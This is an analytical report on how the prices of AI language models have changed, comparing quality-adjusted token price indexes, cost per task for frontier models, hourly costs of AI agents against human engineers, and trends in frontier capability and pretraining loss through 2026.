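| | Price | Capability on scale 1 | Capability on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $2 | 0 | 0 |
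| Q | $4 | 1 | 2 |
| R (new) | $4 | 2 | 3 |
| Price increase per unit, from P and Q | | 2× | 1.41× |
| Earlier cost of R's capability | | $8.00 | $5.66 |
| Fall in price | | 50% | 29% |

Both scales rank the models in the same order, and on both R is one unit better than Q. But scale 2 puts P and Q further apart, so the same $2 difference in price is spread over two units of capability instead of one. R's one-unit improvement is then worth $1 instead of $2. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not change the value of that improvement, because R's lead over Q would grow in proportion.

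This is close to what happened in Zhu's data. With all ten anchors, the median β was 1.00, so a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much. Without the six, β was 0.48, and such a model cost about 1.6 times as much. The capability gain over the period was similar in both cases, at 1.48 and 1.55 standard deviations, or roughly one a year. Removing the six anchors therefore roughly halved the value of that improvement, as measured by β, but hardly changed its size.

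Removing the six anchors even reverses the trend in β. With all ten, the extra price of a model one standard deviation better fell from about 3.5 times to 1.9 times between the earliest and latest estimates. Without the six, it rose from about 1.3 times to 1.6 times. The two scales rank the models almost identically, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether customers now pay a larger or smaller premium for capability.

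The evidence for this sensitivity is weaker under the headline method, where removing the suspect anchors lowers the rate by only 0.17 and the interval for that change includes zero. Without those anchors, two of the three rates have intervals that include no fall in prices. Still, the central estimate in all six cells of the table is at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate.

### The price of a completed task

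The list price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises, so Zhu also built an index per completed task, multiplying each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of that index, starting in different months, gave yearly changes in log price of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48. The uncertainty interval for each estimate included both rises and falls. The November revision withdraws the result on price per task from the paper's first version because the data do not establish it.

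The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month, so about two thirds of the observations combine an old price with a later token count. If an update in early 2026 had let a model finish its work with half the tokens, the index would have missed the saving. Monthly token counts would fix this, but nobody can get past counts from price pages.

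### Other indexes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has built its own index from cloud providers' published prices. In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) reported that quality-adjusted prices fell by 80% on average in two years, and that cheaper and better models replaced 30% of the models on the price–performance frontier every month. Zhu dates the 80% fall to between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 58% a year.

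*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that prices for text models alone fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That is about 51% a year over 27 months, slower than the earlier index, which fell by the same total in 22 months. The slower rate fits Zhu's finding that prices stopped falling in early 2026, but the comparison is loose because the earlier index also covered image and audio models.

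Several choices behind these indexes could change the measured rate of price decline. According to the OECD's methodological note *AIKoD data*, quality is a weighted average of several benchmarks, and a model's price is the average over all the providers that offer it. A buyer who always uses the cheapest host could therefore see prices fall faster. The database also covers Chinese providers poorly. Zhu adds that the weights for combining kinds of model are based on assumed demand rather than recorded purchases.

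The OECD tries to account for hidden reasoning by multiplying a model's output price by a coefficient, which its note defines as visible output tokens divided by all output tokens, including reasoning. If a model writes 1,000 visible tokens and 4,000 hidden ones, the coefficient would be 0.2, which would make a reasoning model look cheaper. Multiplying by the inverse, 5, would give the correct cost per visible token. The definition in the note is probably inverted, but the note doesn't make clear which version the calculations use.

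In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) adjust for quality by dividing each model's token price by its score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They chose this method over hedonic regression, which they argue works for products with a stable list of measurable features, whereas AI tends to improve in jumps. Their sample covers 21 releases by leading labs between March 2023 and March 2026, but they left two outliers, including DeepSeek-R1, out of the trend. The unadjusted price of the remaining models fell 24.5% a year, and the adjusted price fell 38.5%.

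That is close to Zhu's 40%, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Dividing by a score makes sense only if zero on the scale means no capability, but this index's zero is arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 150 counts as a 15% improvement. If Epoch AI had numbered the scale 100 points lower, that rise would be from 30 to 50, or 67%. A hedonic regression avoids this problem because adding the same amount to every model's capability score leaves the month effects unchanged.

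Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, asked whether prices fall at different speeds in different parts of the market. Du compiled 62 launch prices and other milestones by hand, sorted them into three tiers by input price, and fitted a constant rate of decline to each tier. The yearly declines below are calculated from each tier's half-life, the time its price takes to halve.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Records | Half-life | Yearly fall | Share of price variation explained by date |
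|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | below $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | above $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

The study suggests that cheap models get cheaper quickly while flagship prices follow no clear trend. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it because it sorts models by price. A flagship that drops below $5 leaves the flagship tier, so the flagship trend excludes its new price. Claude Opus 5.5, which led the Artificial Analysis index in September at $4, would count as a mid-tier model.

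Du also doesn't apply the tiers consistently. The fitted line for the mid tier starts at about $61, twelve times the tier's upper limit, and the example of a typical mid-tier path begins with GPT-4 at $30, which Du elsewhere lists as a flagship. With so few records, moving one or two to another tier could change the half-lives considerably. Du doesn't adjust the rates for quality either, so they measure how much labs charge for a position in the range and are a poor measure of the price of capability.

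### Why one estimate is 40% and another is 13-fold

Epoch AI reports that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or 92%. Zhu reports a yearly fall of 40%, or about 1.7-fold.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens, each model against itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7%, or 1.07× |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens, all models at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40%, or 1.7× |
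| Bontadini and colleagues | Tokens, leading labs' releases, divided by a capability score | March 2023 to March 2026 | 38.5%, or 1.6× |
| OECD, text models | Tokens, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | about 51%, or 2× |
| Epoch AI | Questions, cheapest way to reach a score | since 2023 | 92%, or 13× |

Part of the gap comes from tracking only the cheapest model instead of all of them. Suppose ten equally capable models cost $10 each, and an eleventh, just as capable, arrives at $1. The lowest price falls by 90%. The average log price across all the models falls by only 0.21, equivalent to a 19% price cut. Both figures are correct, but only buyers who switch to the new model get the 90% cut.

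This explains less of the gap than one might expect. Zhu found that the price per token of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell 37% a year, slightly less than the index for all models. For the cheapest model above the 75th percentile, the price fell 57% a year, or 2.3-fold, which is still far from 13-fold, and the estimate ranged widely across plausible capability values. The faster rate at the higher threshold fits Epoch AI's finding that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score.

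Zhu's cheapest-model test still uses tokens as its unit, while Epoch AI uses questions answered. A model that needs fewer tokens makes answers cheaper even at an unchanged token price, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. A token index can account for such a model's higher scores but not for its shorter answers.

The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may rise even as quality-adjusted token prices fall, because agents use so many more tokens per task. Epoch AI's method leaves out most of this effect because it looks for the cheapest combination of model and effort setting that reaches a given score, while a company that moves from a chatbot to an agent is buying different, longer work. How much of the gap comes from token use is unknown, because Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

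The period covered also affects the estimates, but it can't be the main reason they differ. Bontadini and colleagues cover almost the same years as Epoch AI and still find that prices fell only 38.5% a year. In Zhu's data, though, the rate ranges from about 59% a year during 2025 to no measurable fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu's headline window also ends before the price cuts of September 2026, so it misses GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. It probably also misses the effect of the 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI announced on 30 July. The new models would probably lower a hedonic index, since Opus 5.5 was both better and 20% cheaper per token than Opus 5. The size of the effect is hard to guess, but a single cheap model can matter, as GPT-5 nano did. The cut to GPT-5.6 Luna would barely move a matched-model index, even though the model was already on sale. An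 80% cut is a fall of 1.61 in log price, which lowers the average across 295 equally weighted listings by about half a percent.

Zhu's index gives a model with a handful of users the same weight as one with millions, which is far from what buyers experience, because public sources don't record sales over the whole period. Zhu could test the effect of weighting only for 56 models in 2025, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. The quality-adjusted price of these models fell about 7-fold a year (1.94 in logs) when each counted equally and about 21-fold (3.07 in logs) when weighted by tokens used. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure lies between the two. Even the unweighted fall is much faster than the headline 40%, so the choice of models and the simpler regression in this test must matter too. The test covers only one year on one marketplace, so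 it can't show how much weighting would change the main index.

Weighting by use can also make prices appear to rise. The data company Silicon Data publishes an index that, according to Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, tracks the average price the market pays per million tokens, weighted by spending. Unlike a hedonic index, it doesn't hold capability constant. If a company replaces a $1 model with a better one at $5, the average price it pays rises fivefold, even though neither model's price has changed.

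In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the index had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023. The article describes this as a doubling of spending on language models. If Salas's description is right, the average price buyers paid per token doubled, most likely because they moved to more expensive models. The index then began to fall. A September article in Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed the fall to a split between expensive frontier models for a few technology-heavy firms and everyday AI for everyone else. Park's *Three Labs Cut Frontier Prices in 72 Hours* puts the index at $0.97 on 1 September, its first reading below a dollar.

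## The cost of the best available performance

Customers who want the highest score on sale can face rising costs in the same years that every fixed score gets cheaper. These invented numbers show how:

| Cost per task | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 50 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Score of 70 | not on sale | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Score of 85 | not on sale | not on sale | $9.00 |
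| Highest score on sale | $1.00 | $3.00 | $9.00 |

Once a model has reached a score, that score gets ten times cheaper each year. Yet the highest score costs three times as much each year. In year 2 a score of 70 costs 30 times as much as a score of 50, and a score of 50 costs a tenth of what it did in year 1, so the top price rises by 30 ÷ 10 = 3. In general:

yearly growth in the cost of the highest score = (cost of the new highest score ÷ cost of the old one, at the same date) ÷ (yearly fall at a fixed score)

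Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The price of a fixed score fell 5× to 10× a year, while the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year. By the formula above, at any given date, the current year's best score cost roughly 15 to 180 times as much as the previous year's best. They attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. Their most extreme example is OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 a task at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

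The range of 3× to 18× comes from very few models. Only seven set a record on GPQA Diamond during the study period, and five did on each of the other two benchmarks, so one unusually expensive release could change the rate substantially.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from spending more. They fitted a time trend to the transformed benchmark scores, then fitted it again with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. For models on the price frontier, the yearly gains were:

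| Benchmark | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at constant cost | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |
| AIME practice exams | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond therefore coincided with higher spending, compared with much less of the progress in coding and mathematics. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved those two skills without directly raising the cost of inference. When they used only the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference to the trend. A regression probably can't separate the effect of cost from that of time with so few models and with costs that rose over time.

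### Flagship prices in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at a list price of $8 for input and $40 for output, 20% below both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) describes the launch as part of a price war. Eight days later, GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale at the same prices, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Rereading a million cached tokens costs $0.20 on Fable 5.2 and $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

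Whether these prices are higher than a year earlier depends on which older model counts as the flagship. AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.2* dates that model to 10 December 2025 and lists it at $1.75 for input and $14 for output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4.6 times as much for input and 2.9 times as much for output. But OpenAI also sold GPT-5.2 Pro, which ScriptByAI lists at $21 and $168. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 62% less than Pro for input and 76% less for output. Pro is the better comparison for a customer who wanted OpenAI's best model regardless of price. Anthropic's top list price has also fallen. In June it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview.

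The cost per task has moved the other way, at least for Anthropic's flagship. Artificial Analysis measures it as the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index, but the tasks change. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index, with harder tests, and GPT-6 Astra's cost per task went from $3.26 to $6.24 although its list price had not changed. Costs from before October are therefore a poor guide to how much more a flagship costs now than it did a year ago. Within version 5, at maximum effort, the figures are:

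| Model | Released | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | early September | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 58 | $10.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | mid-November | 57 | about $0.94 |

At the end of October, the highest available score was 58, at a cost of $10.04. Two weeks later it was 65, at 2.6 times that cost. GPT-6.2 Sol then matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 for about 15% of Astra's cost, so in mid-November a score of 65 cost about 28 times as much as a score of 57.

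Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 a task on the same index. Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much, even though Anthropic cut its prices for input, output and cache reads by 20% each. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, Fable 5.2 must have used about 2.5 times as many tokens (26.54 ÷ 13.04 ÷ 0.8). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million output tokens over the whole index, nearly four times the median for comparable models. Those output tokens cost $11,000. Each task took 44 minutes on average, against a median of 13.

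The step before that, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, also raised the cost per task, by 20%, despite a 75% cut in the price of cache reads, according to an Artificial Analysis post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Together the two steps raised the cost about 2.4-fold in five months, or roughly 8× a year, which is within Gundlach and colleagues' range. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different versions of the index.

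GPT-6.2 Astra is probably much cheaper to run than Fable 5.2. If it used as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra, it would cost between $2.50 and $5.00 a task at its lower prices, depending on how much of the bill is for cached input. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models need fewer output tokens, which would lower the cost further. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored five points more than its predecessor, so a lab can raise its own best score without raising its cost, though Fable 5.2 has the best score on the market.

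### Ord's argument that the cost will last

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that rising inference costs will hold back both AI progress and its use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) restates the argument before replying to it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs.
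2. More reinforcement learning without longer outputs brings poor returns. It takes about 10,000 times as much training compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.
3. A lab can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for inference again at every use.
4. Further gains from computing power will therefore be weaker than past ones, and they will carry a lasting cost per use.

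The claim about longer outputs has some support in the 2026 models. Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and Fable 5.2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens as Fable 5.1 to get its record score. But GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and scored two points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much, however, so the cost per task stayed about the same. Better models don't have to use more tokens, though customers may pay for the improvement through a higher token price.

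The figure of 10,000 is the weakest part. Ord took it from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for training is roughly half the slope for inference, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times the compute. Taking the four percentages literally gives about 4,000. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the charts contain few points. It also cites a study, at much smaller scale, in which one training algorithm had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope would cut 10,000 to 100 and eliminate the disadvantage of reinforcement learning. Ord found the o1 charts broadly consistent with the results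 of o3 and GPT-5, so the pattern may be real for those models even if the number is not reliable.

The claim about recurring cost is true of any single model. If a lab spends an extra $500 million on training and its customers run five billion tasks, the extra training adds $0.10 to the cost of each task, or $0.05 if they run ten billion. An extra $0.10 of inference per task doesn't shrink as customers run more tasks.

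Epoch AI argues that a capability doesn't stay expensive, because the price of reaching a given performance level falls by very roughly 5× to 10× a year. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the saving was about threefold, equivalent to about 5× a year. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If the price falls 10× a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 5× a year, it still costs $2,000 after two years.

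Epoch AI raises two doubts about its own reply. Very small models may never have strong general skills as agents, however well labs distill them, which would limit how far the price can fall. Distilled models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured price declines may be larger than the real ones.

Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of its score for $0.72 a task instead of $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). After about two and a half months, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra at about 15% of the cost, a faster fall than the 66% a quarter that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores. On a separate index of coding agents, however, GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower still, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

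So the cost of any particular capability does fall, but whoever needs the newest one keeps paying a high price. Epoch AI's reply is more convincing about the use of AI than about its progress. Reinforcement learning consumes inference, since the model has to attempt huge numbers of tasks, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the cost of that training to rise along with the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks. Labs work at the frontier, where costs have not yet fallen. Cheaper tokens help them too, but it is unclear whether they help enough to offset longer tasks.

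### What an hour of AI work costs

A high cost per task may still be a bargain if the task would take a person days, so in December 2025 Ord tried to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work. He used data from METR, which measures what agents can do. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and reports each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate. Ord divided the cost of reaching a horizon by the length of that horizon, so a model that needs $20 a task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour.

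At their cheapest, the agents in his sample ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. A human software engineer cost about $120. Near the limit of what each model could do, the cost was much higher:

| Model | Task length | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Grok 4 | start of its plateau | $13 |

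Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending and that practical use would increasingly lag behind the trend. He warned that the costs for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on the price of o1 and could be several times too high.

A 2026 analysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it divided the token cost of successful runs on tasks near the 50% horizon by the cost of having a person do the same tasks. For current frontier models the ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. At Ord's $120 an hour, that is $3.60 for an hour's worth of human work.

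The two results differ mainly because Ord used the budget that a model needed, while the later analysis used what its runs actually cost. Suppose a model needs a limit of $40 a task to reach its full horizon of 1.6 hours, because its successes include a four-hour task that costs $40. Ord's method gives $40 ÷ 1.6 = $25 an hour, although that task costs only $10 an hour and most others cost less. In the real data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of over $10 a task. Across models, the later analysis found that the method overstated the median hourly cost by 9 to 64 times. Ord's figures are therefore better read as the spending limit a buyer would have to allow than as the average bill.

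The 3% figure is biased because it counts only successful runs, and the long tasks that a model solves are probably the cheap ones. An attempt at the 50% horizon fails about half the time, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success is 3% ÷ 0.5, or 6% of the human cost. When the author included failed runs, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 and hardly changed for most other models. Token prices also introduce error, because METR's data did not separate input from output tokens and the author used a simple average of the two prices. Neither problem looks large enough to raise the model's cost from 3% to 100% of the human cost.

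Fable 5.2 costs far more than the models in that data, but its $26.54 per index task would pay for only about 13 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. For larger jobs, Anthropic says the model can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies or smaller models that each take part of the job. A thousand subagents that each used as much as one index task would cost about $26,500, or five and a half weeks of the same engineer's time. Whether that is good value depends on the job, and METR's tasks are too short to settle it.

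### When a task becomes affordable

Forecasts of automation often extend a trend in what the best models can do, such as METR's time horizons. These forecasts estimate when a task will become possible, but it may not become affordable until later. The length of the delay depends on the task's initial cost and how fast that cost falls.

Let H be what a person charges for the task, C what one attempt by the model costs, V the cost of checking the attempt, and R the success rate. Using the model saves money if:

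C + V < R × H

The expected cost is below H exactly when C + V < R × H, whether the buyer retries until the model succeeds or hands each failure to a person. It is (C + V) ÷ R in the first case and C + V + (1 − R) × H in the second.

Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 an attempt. With a 50% success rate and free checking, it saves money when H exceeds $53, which means on tasks that take an engineer more than about 27 minutes. If someone spends ten minutes checking each attempt, at a cost of $20, the threshold rises to about 47 minutes.

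If the model is too expensive at first, the wait is:

wait in years = ln(starting cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

The affordable cost is R × H − V. For three starting points and three rates of decline, the formula gives these waits:

| Starting cost ÷ affordable cost | Cost falls 3× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 17 months | 12 months |
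| 100 | 50 months | 34 months | 24 months |

Even Ord's highest estimate implies a short wait. At $350 an hour, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as the engineer. With free checking and no failed attempts, the gap closes in about six months if costs fall 10× a year, or eight months if they fall 5×. With a 50% success rate, the affordable cost halves and the wait is nine to thirteen months. The later analysis implies no wait for most tasks at the 50% horizon, because they already cost a few per cent of what a person would.

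The 2026 analysis of METR's data also estimated how long a task agents could complete if spending was capped at a fixed share of the human cost. With caps from a quarter down to a thirty-second, the horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap. A cap that halves the horizon therefore delays each milestone by one doubling, or about three months, and the delay does not grow over time. This contradicts Ord's expectation that the lag would keep growing, at least for models released up to early 2026.

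Gundlach and colleagues found a similar lag on the AIME exams, where $0.10 bought about the same score as $1.00 had three months earlier. That tenfold drop in three months is much faster than the 11.7× per year in their regression, so it probably reflects a period when costs fell unusually fast.

These estimates work best for tasks that a computer can mark, because the cost of having a person check the work can cancel out any saving. Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours, so H is $240, and the model succeeds half the time. If checking takes half an hour, V is $60 and the model saves money when an attempt costs less than $60. If checking takes an hour, V is $120, which equals R × H, and even a free model saves nothing. The model would then save money only if it succeeded more often or someone found a quicker way to check its work.

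## Whether labs have moved from raising capability to cutting cost

Through 2026, labs raised the best performance on sale while they cut the price of nearly everything below it. A list of cheap releases is therefore not enough to show that labs have turned from capability to cost. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The models that labs now release mainly lower the cost of performance that buyers could already get.
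2. Capability at the frontier has slowed.
3. Labs have moved money, chips and researchers from raising capability to cutting cost.

Only the last premise is about what labs are trying to do, and the others are weak evidence for it. A lab can release cheap models every month while its best in-house model improves faster than ever. A lab whose research has stalled may be spending more than before to restart progress.

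### How far cheap models trail the best

Five notable models came out between 21 and 28 September 2026, and four of them (Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5) did not beat the best model already on sale. But over the longer period from June to November, Anthropic and OpenAI also released Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fable 5.2 raised the top score on the Artificial Analysis index from 58 to 65.

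A steadier measure is how far the cheap models trail the best one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, allows this comparison even when models took different tests. As Zhu does, Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from all the scores it has. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Epoch AI's list, the smallest models in three OpenAI generations compare with the record at the time as follows:

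| Small model | Its score | Record at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, August 2025 | 141.1 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, March 2026 | 146.3 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 156.2 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 6.3 |

Luna's score was five months behind the record, compared with about eleven months for GPT-5.4 Nano. Cheap models therefore gained on the best ones in mid-2026, although part of Luna's lead over the nano models may reflect a higher position in the product range.

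### Capability on broad indexes

The gap between cheap and expensive models can shrink because the cheap ones improve faster or because the best ones improve more slowly. The ECI record has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024, and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons starting in October 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that those horizons double roughly every four months, down from seven.

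Most of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where labs have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The size of an ECI point also depends on the statistical model behind the index, so 14 points in 2025 may not represent as much progress as 14 points in 2023, or may represent more.

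People who saw a slowdown in the summer of 2026 had some evidence for it. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 in April, and Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 in June. No model had beaten that by early August, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came out in July. At 14 points a year, the record should have risen by almost 4 points between late April and early August, but it rose by less than one. However, each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so a three-point shortfall over one season could easily be noise.

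Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, and progress on that version sped up in the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Claude Mythos Preview about 161 in April. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. The estimated acceleration depends on where the trend line breaks. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the higher rate is based on very few models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding by agents, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics.

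In December Anthropic published newer scores on its version of the index. Fable 5 scored 169.9 and Fable 5.2, five months later, 179.4. That is about 23 points a year, faster than the 15.5 Anthropic had estimated for the period before Opus 4.5. Neither index supports the claim that the frontier slowed over 2026 as a whole.

### GPT-5 as an earlier test case

Commentators had announced a plateau before, after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The name led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but users compared the model with o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3 on the ECI, just outside o3's margin of error.

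GPT-5 was nearly 24 points better than the original GPT-4, while GPT-4 had been 8 to 13 points better than GPT-3.5, depending on the version. But the 24-point gain took 29 months and came in steps, through o1 and then o3, so no single release felt like a leap. GPT-5 and the models that followed it were on the same trend line. The record score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5, ten months later.

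GPT-5's training compute added to the impression of a plateau. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, its very large model of February 2025. GPT-5 was the first major GPT release that did not use more training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's explanation was that extra compute improved models more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, and it expected the next generation to use more compute again. GPT-4.5 fits that explanation, since it had a much larger pretraining run than o3 but scored lower on the ECI, at 137.6 against 147.1.

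Critics in 2025 were therefore right that making pretraining runs bigger had stopped driving OpenAI's progress, but they mistakenly inferred that progress itself had stopped. Fifteen months later, OpenAI published measurements that showed how right they were about pretraining.

### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

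loss = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is 1.07, most of which comes from the token with probability 0.1. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, and e^(−loss) is the typical probability that the model gives to the right token.

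*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published this figure for OpenAI's models on 22 November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that tracking how well labs train predictors of text is the key to understanding progress in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the test text as a fixed sample from OpenAI's own code, held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 were still at 0.904, but GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November at 0.732. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose from 40% for GPT-4o to 48% for the unreleased model.

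Nearly all of the improvement in loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. Cotra and colleagues at METR fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as proof of the title's claim.

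There are two reasons for caution about the sudden bend. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the later fall look steeper by comparison. The tokenizer change could not have caused the fall in 2026.

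Even a real bend may not mean that research has become seven times faster. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power in a few large steps. If that is right, the steep part of the curve is a one-off catch-up and should flatten. If the seven-fold rate of 0.156 a year continued instead, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, or by February 2027. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

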